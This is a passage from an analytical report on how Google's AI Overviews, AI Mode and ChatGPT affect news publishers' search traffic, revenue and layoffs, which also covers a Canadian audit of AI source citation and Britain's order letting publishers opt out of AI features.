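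The AI Mode group was also less satisfied, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5 against 4.0 in the other groups, and its members left the study in much larger numbers. Some installed other extensions that forced Google back to a plain list of links. The ratings come from the people who stayed, who probably minded AI Mode less than those who left.

The researchers treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out. The experiment also forced AI Mode on people for every search, including those for a shop's opening hours. People who choose AI Mode may like it better, and may use it mainly for questions that would seldom have led to a click.

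### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment covered Americans using Chrome on a desktop computer, so it provides no evidence about phones, where an Overview can fill the whole screen. The participants were all active internet users who had agreed, for money, to install software that recorded their browsing. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, called for about 1,500 participants, and the study got about 70% of that. The smaller sample matters little for the main result, which is large and clear, but it makes changes in the number of searches harder to detect.

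Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all websites, including shops, recipe sites and universities, and don't report a separate figure for news. For publishers, this is the study's most important limit. A news site could lose fewer clicks than average because Google shows no Overview for searches directly about breaking news, or more than average because an Overview can easily replace an article written to answer one factual question.

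In August 2026, Wang and four colleagues published a second randomised experiment, *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience*. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) lists it beside Agarwal and Sen's paper as research on how Google's summaries affect traffic to publishers. As its title indicates, the second experiment reached the same two conclusions as the first, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke of one sample.

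### Google's account of the clicks

Google has said that the clicks it sends to websites are broadly stable in number and improving in quality. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, has called clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks", meaning that these visitors stay longer and are more ready to buy. Nick Fox, another Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

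Agarwal and Sen tested Reid's claim about the quality of clicks. After each click, they recorded whether the person used the back button to return to Google, whether the visit lasted less than ten seconds with no further action, and how long the person stayed on the page. If Overviews mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining clicks in the control group, which saw Overviews, should have looked better on these measures than those in the group without them. None of the measures differed between the groups. Time on a page is hard to record accurately, and Agarwal and Sen didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, so Reid could still be right about those.

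The claim about stable numbers and the experiment's result can both be true. If Overviews reduced clicks per search by 16% while the number of searches grew by 19%, total clicks would stay about the same. But searches can grow for reasons unrelated to Overviews, such as more people using phones, and in that case total clicks would have risen without Overviews. Total clicks can also stay stable while some sites lose many clicks and others gain them. Only Google has records of searches and clicks for all its users.

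Another figure that seems to favour Google comes from Semrush, a marketing-software firm. AdExchanger reports that Semrush found the zero-click rate for search terms that bring up Overviews fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% that October. People may be learning to use the links. But Google was also adding Overviews to more kinds of search, and if these included searches that usually end in a click, the average would have fallen even if nobody changed their behaviour.

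### English Wikipedia against German and French

Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of the visits each article gets from search engines, so researchers can study the effect of Overviews on a single large site over months. Google gave Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but did not make them a standard part of search in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to study Wikipedia, where about 40% of the English edition's readers are in the United States. It matches roughly 500,000 English articles with the German articles on the same subjects, and a similar number with French ones, and follows them from December 2023 to December 2024.

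The average English article in the German comparison got 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 16%. Its German counterpart fell from 624 to 557, or 11%, although Google wasn't showing Overviews there. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute only the difference between the two falls to Overviews, which comes to 5.45%. The French comparison gives 4.82%. Comparing only English Wikipedia before and after May 2024 would have made the effect of Overviews look about three times as large.

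The Wikipedia percentages are much smaller than the 38% in the experiment, partly because they average over all search visits, including those from countries without Overviews and from searches that produced none. The experiment counted only searches on which an Overview appeared. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, a 5% fall overall would mean that search visits from the United States fell by about 13%. That is a rough upper figure, because Google extended Overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024. Overviews also often cite Wikipedia, so their links may have brought back some readers.

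The estimate is less secure than an experimental one because it assumes that the English, German and French editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would hold if other causes had made the editions diverge by up to about 40% of their largest divergence before May 2024 in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one, but a divergence as large as the earlier one would put it in doubt. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, but the researchers trust it less because the two audiences differ so much. Both Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate from the same project of about 15%, roughly three times the current one.

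### The site that gained

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of separate communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but excludes them from AI Overviews. They therefore compared 70,683 non-adult communities with 34,329 adult ones, before and after Google expanded Overviews to six more countries on 15 August 2024. Daily comments in the non-adult communities rose 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose 12.4%. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains, which suggests that Overviews were leading people to discussions they would not have found otherwise.

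The researchers used a language model to separate communities that depend on discussion, such as those offering personal advice, from those where a visitor could get most of the value by reading posts. Discussion communities gained an average of 17.6 comments a day and the others 7.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a summary can replace looking up a fact but not reading and joining an argument. They put news in the easily replaced group, along with sports scores and reference material.

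Even this advantage may have been temporary. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, discussion communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. In AI Mode, users can ask follow-up questions without leaving Google, so they have less reason to ask them in a discussion community.

The study measures comments, not visits, and a site can gain commenters while losing readers who don't comment. Its control group is also unusual, since hardly anyone takes part in both kinds of community. Some of the gain may have come from changes other than Overviews, because Reddit had made a data-sharing agreement with Google, and Google updated its ranking of ordinary results in the same month as the expansion. The study still shows that the effect of AI answers depends on what a site offers. A newspaper's closest equivalent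 to a Reddit argument is probably a columnist's work or a well-run comment section, and its closest equivalent to a replaceable fact is probably the list of schools with lead in their water.

### Visits from ChatGPT

ChatGPT sends people to websites much less often than Google does. Shi and colleagues studied the desktop browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. They traced each website visit to the Google search or ChatGPT session it came from. People visited at least one website from 31.1% of Google searches, but from only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

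In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who use chatbots for news reported clicking through far more often than Shi and colleagues found, but their study counted every use of ChatGPT, including homework and computer code.

Advertising-funded sites had a 27.5 percentage point smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, while reference works, software tools and subscription sites had larger shares. A newspaper with a paywall might therefore do somewhat better from ChatGPT than a free one, although the researchers didn't separate newspapers from other subscription sites.

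A low click rate doesn't show that ChatGPT takes readers from other sites, because someone who asks it to polish a job application would not have visited a newspaper instead. It matters more whether people use search engines less once they have ChatGPT, and the evidence on that is mixed. Households that started using it regularly made about 39% fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo 20 to 30 weeks later, compared with households that had not yet started. But people choose when to start, perhaps because of a new job or course, which could itself change how much they search.

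OpenAI provided a better test on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, because the households that gained access hadn't chosen the date. Shi and colleagues compared 945 of these households with 429 that used Google's Gemini. They found no overall change in conventional searching, though they could not rule out a rise or fall of almost four searches a week. Households that had searched little beforehand cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or about 36%. According to PPC Land, an earlier version of the paper put the overall fall at 9.4%.

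People seem to have given up mainly searches for online tools and product pages, though this result weakens when the researchers change their method. The study doesn't show a loss of searches for news, which fits with the finding of OpenAI's own expert that people visited the publishers' sites as often after starting to use ChatGPT as before. However, the records end in July 2025, and ChatGPT has grown a great deal since. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that people were making one-fifth as many searches on ChatGPT as on Google.

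### What a news site might lose

The experimental figures can give a rough idea of the loss to a single site. Without Overviews, 100 Google searches would lead to 61 clicks, or 0.61 per search. If Google shows an Overview on 42 of them, those lead to about 16 clicks, at 0.38 each, and the other 58 still lead to about 35. The total falls to 51, a loss of about 16%. A news site that gets 40% of its visits from search and loses clicks at this average rate would lose about 6% of all its visits.

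The experiment's own totals are close to this. Over all searches, the control group made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by the group without Overviews. The difference in clicks per person over the two weeks was smaller, about 15%, because the group without Overviews happened to search slightly less.

The result depends heavily on how often Overviews appear:

| Share of searches with an Overview | Clicks per 100 searches | Loss of search clicks | Loss of all visits, if 40% come from search |
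|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 59 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 42% | 51 | 16% | 6% |
| 67% | 46 | 25% | 10% |

The 67% is the rate that Aral and colleagues found for queries they chose themselves, so it is higher than most people would see in ordinary use. The 10% is a guess at the rate for news, a little above the 7.5% that Xu and colleagues found for trending political searches. If 10% is about right and the 38% reduction holds for news, Overviews take very few visits from a typical news site. AI Mode could take far more. If everyone moved to it and clicked as rarely as the people in the experiment, the site would lose about 44% of its search clicks and nearly 18% of its visits.

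A single rate for news is also too simple, because a newspaper publishes different kinds of article. Suppose that 30 of every 100 visits to the city newspaper come from searches about the day's events, where Overviews appear 10% of the time. Another 10 come from searches for background, such as how lead gets into tap water, where Overviews appear 80% of the time. The paper would lose about one visit from the news searches and three from the background searches, or 4% of all its visits. Background articles would bring in a quarter of its search visits but account for nearly three-quarters of the loss.

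## What has happened to news publishers' traffic and revenue

Based on the click experiment's figures, AI Overviews would reduce a typical news site's total visits by a few per cent. Many publishers have lost far more than that since 2024. Either AI answers reduce visits by more than the experiment could detect, or publishers have also lost visits for other reasons.

### Visits from Google

The most widely quoted figure comes from Chartbeat, which sells publishers software for measuring their traffic. It analyzed visits to more than 2,500 publishers' sites for the Reuters Institute's January 2026 report on trends in journalism. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google search sent these sites 33% fewer visits worldwide in November 2025 than in November 2024, and 38% fewer in the United States. The falls since May 2023 were smaller, at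 21% worldwide and 22% in the United States.

Search visits must therefore have risen before they fell. If the worldwide level in May 2023 was 100, it was about 118 in November 2024 and 79 a year later. The one-year comparison starts from an unusually busy month because of the US presidential election, and nearly half of the 33% fall only reversed the earlier rise.

Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cited Chartbeat data showing that over two years, search visits fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for sites with more than 100,000. Average page views from all sources fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for the year after an election. Direct visits, and clicks from one page of a site to another, made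 up for part of the loss.

The Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, paid the consultancy DJB Strategies to study eight large British publishing groups with 147 websites and 10.8 billion page views over six months. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports for the association that Google search sent these groups 7.1% fewer visits in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first. Visits fell by about 5% for news publishers and by 18% for publishers of consumer and business titles. Comparing consecutive quarters can't separate a trend from seasonal changes, which probably help explain why search visits to travel articles rose by 22%.

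In the association's breakdown by type of article, search visits to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%, while visits to ordinary news reports fell by 4% and visits to opinion pieces rose by 4%. This suggests that AI Overviews caused part of the loss, since an Overview can easily replace a guide. If readers were losing interest in these publishers, there would be no obvious reason for visits to guides to fall most.

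In the United States, the trade association Digital Content Next surveyed its members and published figures from 19 companies, not all of them in news. Their visits from Google search in May and June 2025 were typically 10% lower than a year earlier, according to *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025). Both associations represent companies that want regulators to act against Google, which is a reason to check their methods but doesn't make the figures wrong.

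### What publishers expect

The Reuters Institute also surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries. On average, they expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. These are opinions, given at the end of a bad year by people whose businesses depend on search traffic.

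The executives were predicting that the decline would slow. A 43% fall over three years is about 17% a year, roughly half the rate Chartbeat had just measured. If search visits kept falling by a third every year, publishers would lose 70% of them in three years.

Reeves's headline prediction is that visits from Google to British publishers will halve by the third quarter of 2027. Reeves extrapolates by applying nine times the 7.1% fall from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 52% of the original visits. Two quarters of data can't show whether the fall will continue at that rate.

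### British audiences in 2025 and 2026

TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* (June 2026) reported that the 20 biggest British news sites had lost 26% of their traffic in a year and that none had gained any. It attributed the figures to Press Gazette's analysis of data from Ipsos, a research company that tracks 25,000 devices belonging to a panel of 10,000 people and combines the results with the websites' own counts.

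Press Gazette's own monthly reports on the Ipsos data don't fit that account. In April 2026, three of the ten biggest British news brands had larger audiences than a year earlier, and the worst performer, the *Daily Mail*, had lost 20.9%. For the top 20 to have lost 26% on average, the next ten would have needed enormous losses. The figures may differ because the 26% refers to visits, while the monthly reports count how many different people used a brand's sites and apps. Someone who switched from reading a newspaper daily to weekly would still count as one person. Without the original analysis, the 26% is weak evidence.

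The monthly reports show a sharp change for the worse in spring 2026. The table combines figures from Press Gazette's *UK top 50 news websites* (2026) and *50 biggest news websites in UK* (2026).

| Month | Brands in the top 50 with a larger audience than a year earlier | Brands in the top ten with a larger audience than a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33 | 10 |
| December 2025 | 26 | 7 |
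| March 2026 | 22 | 6 |
| April 2026 | 13 | 3 |
| May 2026 | 12 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 2 |

All ten of the biggest brands were still gaining readers more than a year after Google brought AI Overviews to Britain in August 2024. The arrival of Overviews alone therefore doesn't explain why audiences held up for so long and then fell within a few weeks. Overviews could still have contributed to the losses in 2026, because Google now shows them on more searches.

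### Changes at Google that have nothing to do with AI answers

Google also sends readers to news sites through Discover, a feed of suggested articles that phone users see without searching. Brooker (2026), in *Biggest UK local newsbrands*, compared the audiences of 75 British local news sites in April 2026 with those of a year earlier. Only 16 had grown, of which 11 belonged to Newsquest and one to its larger rival Reach. Reach owned 18 of the 20 sites with the steepest falls.

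Newsquest's *Oxford Mail* gained 88% while Reach's Leicestershire Live lost 83%. AI Overviews can't explain a gap that large between two local news sites in the same country. Reach's chief content officer, David Higgerson, said the company had benefited more than most from a surge in Discover traffic, then lost it when Google changed its algorithm. He added that much of that audience had lived outside the areas the papers cover. Surrey Live had grown by 320% at the start of 2025 before losing three-quarters of its audience.

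Google's changes to its search rankings have a similar effect. After an update in March 2026, the *New York Times* gained more search visibility than any other American site, according to *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026). A ranking change moves readers from one site to another, so it can explain a single publisher's losses more easily than a fall across 2,500 sites. It could still reduce total traffic to news sites if Google ranked discussion sites or videos above news articles.

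### Readers who were already leaving

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tracked 30 newspaper sites and found that direct visits, in which a reader types the address or opens a bookmark, were already falling before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Visits from search held steady until the launch, and afterwards both declined. It is unclear how much of the fall in search visits AI Overviews caused, because Google also made a major change to its rankings in August 2024.

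American figures suggest that lost search visits are only part of the problem. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, found that monthly visits to the 50 biggest news sites rose from 4 billion in July 2023 to 4.9 billion in July 2024, then fell to 3.1 billion in July 2026. The peak was the month when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot Donald Trump. Visits fell 37% from that peak, but only about 22% from July 2023. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, use Similarweb figures to show a 30% fall from another peak, the election month of November 2024, to August 2026.

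Search supplied about 32% of visits to the 50 sites in 2024 and 30% in 2026. If AI Overviews had been the only cause of the decline, that share would have shrunk much more. Search visits fell by 42% over the two years, which accounts for about 13 percentage points of the 37% fall in total visits. Nearly two-thirds of the lost visits would therefore have come by other routes. This is a rough estimate, because Tobitt's shares are averages that count large and small sites equally. Some readers may also have stopped visiting directly because they no longer came across the site in a search.

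According to Chartbeat, Facebook sent publishers 43% fewer visits in late 2025 than in May 2023, and X sent 46% fewer. These declines help explain why total visits fell over that period, but not why search visits fell in 2025, when Facebook sent 9% more visits than the year before.

People's news habits are also changing. In 2026 the Reuters Institute found that social media and video networks had overtaken news websites and apps as a source of news. Its survey a year earlier found that 40% of people sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. These habits change over years, so they fit the slow decline in direct visits much better than a fall of a third in one year.

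Barry Adams, a search and audience growth consultant quoted by Search Engine Land, calls AI the "obvious scapegoat" and also blames a crowded market, changing habits and paywalls. But the publisher of the technology site The Verge said that much of the site's fall in Google traffic had "lined up pretty clearly" with the rise of AI Overviews, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute's January report, said it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews", as quoted in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*.

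American publishers lost search visits faster than European ones, which Press Gazette attributes to the earlier arrival of AI Overviews and AI Mode in the United States. But the American election distorts this comparison too. Chartbeat's figures show almost the same fall in the United States as worldwide since May 2023.

### From visits to income

Advertising income should follow visits fairly closely, because advertisers pay for views. The *Times* was the only one of the ten biggest English-language news sites to grow in October 2026, with 11% more visits than a year earlier. Its digital advertising income in the previous quarter had risen by 12%. The two figures are close, although the periods don't match exactly and the *Times* can charge more than most for its advertisements.

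Traffic and revenue diverge more at publishers that are losing visits. Ziff Davis owns CNET, IGN, PCMag and other sites, many of which are not news outlets in the ordinary sense. In the third quarter of 2026, Google search sent it 37% fewer visits than a year before, after a 23% fall the previous year, a loss of more than half in two years. Its advertising and performance marketing income fell by only 7.7%, to $186 million (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*).

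This may be partly because many visitors don't come from search. Those who do may also be worth less. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., told investors that advertisers pay less to reach search visitors than any other readers.

His own company has suffered more. Its monthly visitors fell by 14% in a year, from 187 million to 161 million, and its indirect digital advertising, which automated systems place on its pages, fell by 32%. This advertising depends heavily on readers who come from search. The company attributed the fall to fewer readers from search engines, the loss of an advertising partner, and Google's new penalties for sites that interfere with a browser's back button. The accounts don't show how much each contributed, or separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of other changes to search.

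Subscription income falls more slowly than advertising income, because a newspaper loses no subscription money until a lost visitor would have subscribed. Suppose the city newspaper has 10,000 subscribers, loses 30% of them each year and replaces them with 3,000 new ones, 40% of whom first came through search. If search visits fall by a third, it gains only 2,600 new subscribers a year and has 9,600 after the first year, 4% fewer than before. If nothing else changes, the number would eventually settle at about 8,700, a loss of 13%. Advertising income would fall by about 13% straight away if 40% of the paper's visits came from search. The calculation assumes that people who arrive through search subscribe as readily as anyone else. If they don't, the paper will lose fewer subscribers.

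The effect on income also depends on how much a publisher relies on search. In July 2026, search brought the *Wall Street Journal* 10.2 million of its 67.6 million American visits, or 15%. It brought the *Guardian*, which has no paywall, 25.7 million of 71.8 million, or 36%. If both lost a third of their visits from search, the *Journal* would lose 5% of its American visits and the *Guardian* 12%.

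Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a European policy brief, expects subscription newspapers and publicly funded broadcasters to be more resilient in the short term than outlets that depend on advertising. The BBC fits this prediction so far, since its British audience in August 2026 was 6.6% larger than a year earlier, though that figure includes its entertainment services. The brief also repeats a claim that AI Overviews had reduced click rates by 89%, which a group of news outlets made when asking Britain's competition regulator to intervene. The claimed fall is more than twice the one in the randomised experiment.

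No published study appears to have measured how much revenue news publishers have lost because of AI answers. Company accounts come closest, but they don't show what publishers would have earned without AI answers. A publisher could get a better estimate by comparing income from articles that often trigger an AI Overview with income from similar articles that rarely do, but publishers normally keep that data private.

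### Layoffs

On 2 December 2026 Business Insider, a news site owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, told staff it would cut about a quarter of them. In a memo, chief executive Christian Baesler wrote that search and social platforms were sending less reliable traffic and that AI "answers more and more questions directly" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). The company had already cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, when Baesler's predecessor said that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. It now plans a premium subscription and newsletters, videos and events built around individual journalists.

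Search visits to Business Insider's sites fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted on a Claremont McKenna College page. ChatGPT launched after that period began, and Google launched AI Overviews about two-thirds of the way through it, so Overviews can't have caused any losses before then. The figure doesn't show how much of the fall came before or after either launch.

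Layoffs are a poor measure of lost traffic. Managers have a reason to blame outside forces for cuts, and a newsroom that loses a fifth of its reporters will publish less, which can reduce its visits further. AI can also reduce how many staff a company needs. Ziff Davis, for example, plans to employ 10% fewer people by the end of 2026, and AI writes more than 90% of the changes to its software.

### Which Canadian outlets AI systems credit

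AI systems could return some of what they take by naming and linking to their sources. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University tested how often ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok do this for Canadian journalism. The researchers questioned the four systems in February 2026 through the interfaces that software developers use.

The first part of the audit tested the models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, so that the models could draw only on what they had learned in training. For stories old enough to be in the training text, the models showed at least some knowledge in 74% of their answers. In 92% of those answers, they gave no source.

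Bridgman and Owen counted an outlet separately when a model named it as the source of a claim and when a model only recommended it as a place to look:

| Outlet | Named as a source | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| CBC News | 238 | 1,972 |
| *The Globe and Mail* | 93 | 1,206 |
| CTV News | 26 | 1,149 |
| *Toronto Star* | 10 | 133 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | 1 | 3 |

The models named even CBC as a source in only about one in 76 of the 18,134 answers. Grok supplied 95% of the named sources. Claude made 71% of the recommendations, usually when it couldn't answer the question and suggested checking a well-known outlet.

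The researchers chose each day's most widely covered stories, so several outlets had usually reported the same facts. CBC's lead over the *Toronto Star* therefore doesn't prove that the models used the *Star*'s reporting and credited CBC. A better test of fairness would use stories that a single newspaper had uncovered.

In the second part, the researchers turned on web search and asked a general question about each of 140 recent articles from seven outlets. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time and named a Canadian source in the text 28% of the time. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers, depending on the model, so they can credit newspapers far more often than they normally do.

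ChatGPT's answers covered some of the article's distinctive reporting 54% of the time, and Gemini's did so 81% of the time. The answers covered paywalled articles almost as often as free ones (64% against 70%), mostly because another site had published the same news for free. Bridgman and Owen argue that many readers would therefore have little need to open the article. But only 9.5% of the answers were close paraphrases or word-for-word copies, the kinds that copyright law is most likely to reach. The rest of the overlap was partial. A language model judged how much of each article an answer covered.

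The audit didn't record whether anyone clicked. Few people probably do, since generative AI supplied only 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest American news sites in July 2026. Readers who keep seeing a newspaper's name in the answers may still go on to visit its site directly or subscribe. The local papers that the publisher Postmedia owns in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver were almost entirely missing from the answers, so they are unlikely to gain readers this way.

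## Consent, opting out and payment

Until 2026, a newspaper that was losing readers to Google's AI Overviews could keep its articles out of them only by also giving up visits from Google's ordinary search results. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2025 that this was "not commercially viable". Google now lets any site opt out of AI Overviews without losing its place in search, but hardly any seem to have done so.

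### The four controls

Website owners have had four ways to limit what Google does with their pages, which Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, sets out along with their costs:

| Control | Available since | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot, Google's search crawler | Always | Yes | Pages disappear from the results or appear without a description |
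| Forbid text snippets | Always | Yes | Links appear without the lines of text beneath them, so fewer people click |
| Block Google-Extended in robots.txt | September 2023 | No, it only keeps pages out of the training of Gemini models | None |
| Turn on the AI setting in Search Console | 31 August 2026 (17 June for some British sites) | Yes, and out of AI Mode and the AI features in Discover | None, according to Google |

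The city newspaper could lose nearly all its search visits if it blocked Googlebot. Forbidding snippets could also reduce its traffic. The CMA cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. For a paper that gets 40% of its visits from search, that would be a loss of about 18% of all visits, compared with the loss of about 4% from Overviews in the earlier example. This may help explain why only 0.2% of the search listings in Liu's data had no snippet.

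Publishers can block Google-Extended without penalty, but the block covers AI training, while Overviews use grounding, which draws on pages retrieved at the time of a search. Before the new setting became available, Overviews cited sites that blocked Google-Extended on 40% of the results pages where those sites ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked no AI crawler.

The Search Console setting is the first control that removes a site from Overviews without affecting its ordinary listings. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal outside its AI features, but says that sites that opt out will get no visits from those features. An owner can apply the setting to a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory, so the city newspaper could withdraw its investigations section and leave its football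 reports in.

### Was it a tie?

Some scholars call the old arrangement a tie. In a tie, a firm refuses to supply something its trading partners need unless they also accept a second deal, which gets the firm better terms on that deal than it could get separately. The trading partners are usually buyers, as when a company sells its printer only to people who agree to buy its ink. Here they are websites that supply Google with pages. They need a place in Google Search, and to get it they had to let Google use their pages in Overviews.

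A tie like this could hurt publishers, who earn less from their articles and so have less reason to produce them. It could also hurt companies such as OpenAI, which can't offer search traffic in return and have to pay for articles that Google gets free. But it also lets Google use one index for both purposes without negotiating with millions of sites.

Liu divides the case against Google into four claims. The first is that websites can't do without Google Search, and the second is that Google required them to supply content to Overviews in order to appear there. The third is that this condition kept in sites that would otherwise have left Overviews, and the fourth is that publishers earned less or rival AI companies suffered as a result. An American court's 2024 finding that Google has a monopoly in general search supports the first claim, and the table above documents the second. Nobody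 could test the third while every site faced the same penalty for leaving, but a test became possible in 2026, when Google removed the penalty. The fourth depends on prices that outsiders can't see.

### The British order

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that it broke the law. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI features, and must not rank or display those pages differently in ordinary results because they were withheld. Google must also report how users engage with publishers' material in its AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit and link to sources clearly.

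Google objected most to letting publishers opt out page by page, which it said would mean constant re-crawling and an inconsistent experience for users. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling was necessary, and gave Google nine months, until March 2027, to provide this option. It also extended the order to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Publishers had feared that Google would turn to fine-tuning once they opted out of grounding. Google doesn't have to remove articles from models already trained on them.

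The CMA rejected publishers' request for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would make the controls too complicated. Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission first, but the order leaves it to each publisher to opt out. Google may still get withdrawn articles from open datasets.

The order doesn't require Google to pay for anything. The CMA expects the power to withdraw to help publishers negotiate, and it has promised further measures "if needed". Google complained that the order could put it under heavier restrictions than its AI rivals, and it does, since OpenAI has no such duty. The CMA bases the order on Google's power in search, not on the argument that AI companies should follow the same rules as journalists.

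A companion order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), may matter as much. It requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. According to Tobitt's *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out* (2026), Owen Meredith of the *Daily Mail* takes this to mean that an article that best answers a search should appear above the Overview. If he is right, newspapers could gain a lot, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment the lost clicks came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. But the CMA's summary of the order describes only a general standard for ranking.

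### Almost nobody left

Only a site's owner can see whether the Search Console setting is on. Liu therefore looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but no longer appeared among an Overview's sources. In one known case that fits this pattern, Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, turned the setting on from 1 to 29 September and published the results. Shortly before, Overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 pages where it ranked in the top ten. While the setting was on, they cited it on none of 7.

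Sites that had already blocked AI crawlers seemed the most likely to leave. Liu found about 14,600 sites that blocked Google-Extended and 7,250 that blocked only other AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's. About 11,000 of these sites were publishers or news sites. Liu compared the blocking sites with 180,000 that blocked no AI crawler. The main data are archived American results pages for 129,057 search terms, with two pages for each term from before 31 August and one from after.

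The first test covered the week after the setting became available. A data company keeps a dated list of each site's 50 most recent citations in Overviews, so if a site left Overviews, its list would show no citations after the day it left. When the records ended on 7 September, at least 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with full lists had been cited that day or the day before.

The second test ran to mid-November and counted sites that ranked in the top ten but weren't cited in any Overview. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on at least 20 pages, the uncited share was 1.3% and then 0.4% in the two periods before the change, and 2.4% and then 0.4% in the two periods after. The share was much higher for small sites, which often go uncited by chance. It was about 62% for those that ranked on one page, but it didn't rise either.

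Liu's third test followed the same site on the same search term and compared the change for blocking sites with the change for non-blocking sites on the same results pages. If many blockers had left, Overviews would have cited them less often relative to the others. Instead, the citation rate for Google-Extended blockers rose by 1.1 percentage points, from about 43%, though part of that may continue a slow rise that began before August. Adjusting for the trend reduces the estimate to 0.3 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.86 points to a rise of 1.46. Even a fall of 0.86 points would mean that only about 2% of these sites had left, assuming that those sites withdrew completely. The change was close to zero among news sites and publishers that had written the block by hand.

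These estimates limit the weight of very large sites. When every search result counts equally, citations of Google-Extended blockers fell by 2.6 points, because of Amazon, Reddit and the medical archive PubMed Central. Overviews cited Amazon on 60% of its pages before the change, 25% in the first week and 37% in November, whereas a complete withdrawal would have cut its citations to zero. Citations of eBay and Home Depot, which didn't block Google-Extended, fell as far, so Google had probably changed how it chose sources.

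Of the 423 large blocking sites that Liu followed individually, only Reuters dropped out of Google's AI Overviews. It appeared in half the Overviews on results pages where it ranked in September, but in none of 108 in November, while its ordinary search listings kept their snippets. That is consistent with Reuters using Google's new opt-out setting, although it has not said whether it did. Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google for giving them no way to refuse, both stayed in Overviews. Overviews cited Penske's sites on 38% of pages before the change and 43% in October and November.

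Blocking an AI crawler is a weak sign that a site wants to leave Overviews, since AI training brings a site few or no visitors and an Overview brings some. Nearly two-thirds of the Google-Extended blockers used a one-click option from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, so many owners may never have thought about Overviews. The method could also miss a short trial. Eleven weeks is short, but earlier controls spread faster. Of 93 heavily cited sites that now block OpenAI's training crawler, at least 38% did so within 30 days of being able to.

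### Why they stayed

Site owners may have welcomed the mentions and the occasional click from Overviews, or not cared either way. If so, the search penalty for leaving had kept few sites in against their will. Another possibility is that publishers would prefer a world without Overviews, but none of them gains by leaving while its rivals stay.

To illustrate the second reading with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people search for how lead gets into tap water. Without an Overview, the city newspaper and its rival would each get 150 clicks. With an Overview that cites both, each gets 90 from the ordinary results and 10 from links in the Overview. If the city newspaper opts out, it gets only the 90, and the rival may pick up the other 10. Each paper therefore does better by staying in, although both would be better off if the Overview didn't exist. Opting out together wouldn't help them if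 Google could write the same answer from Wikipedia and the water utility's site.

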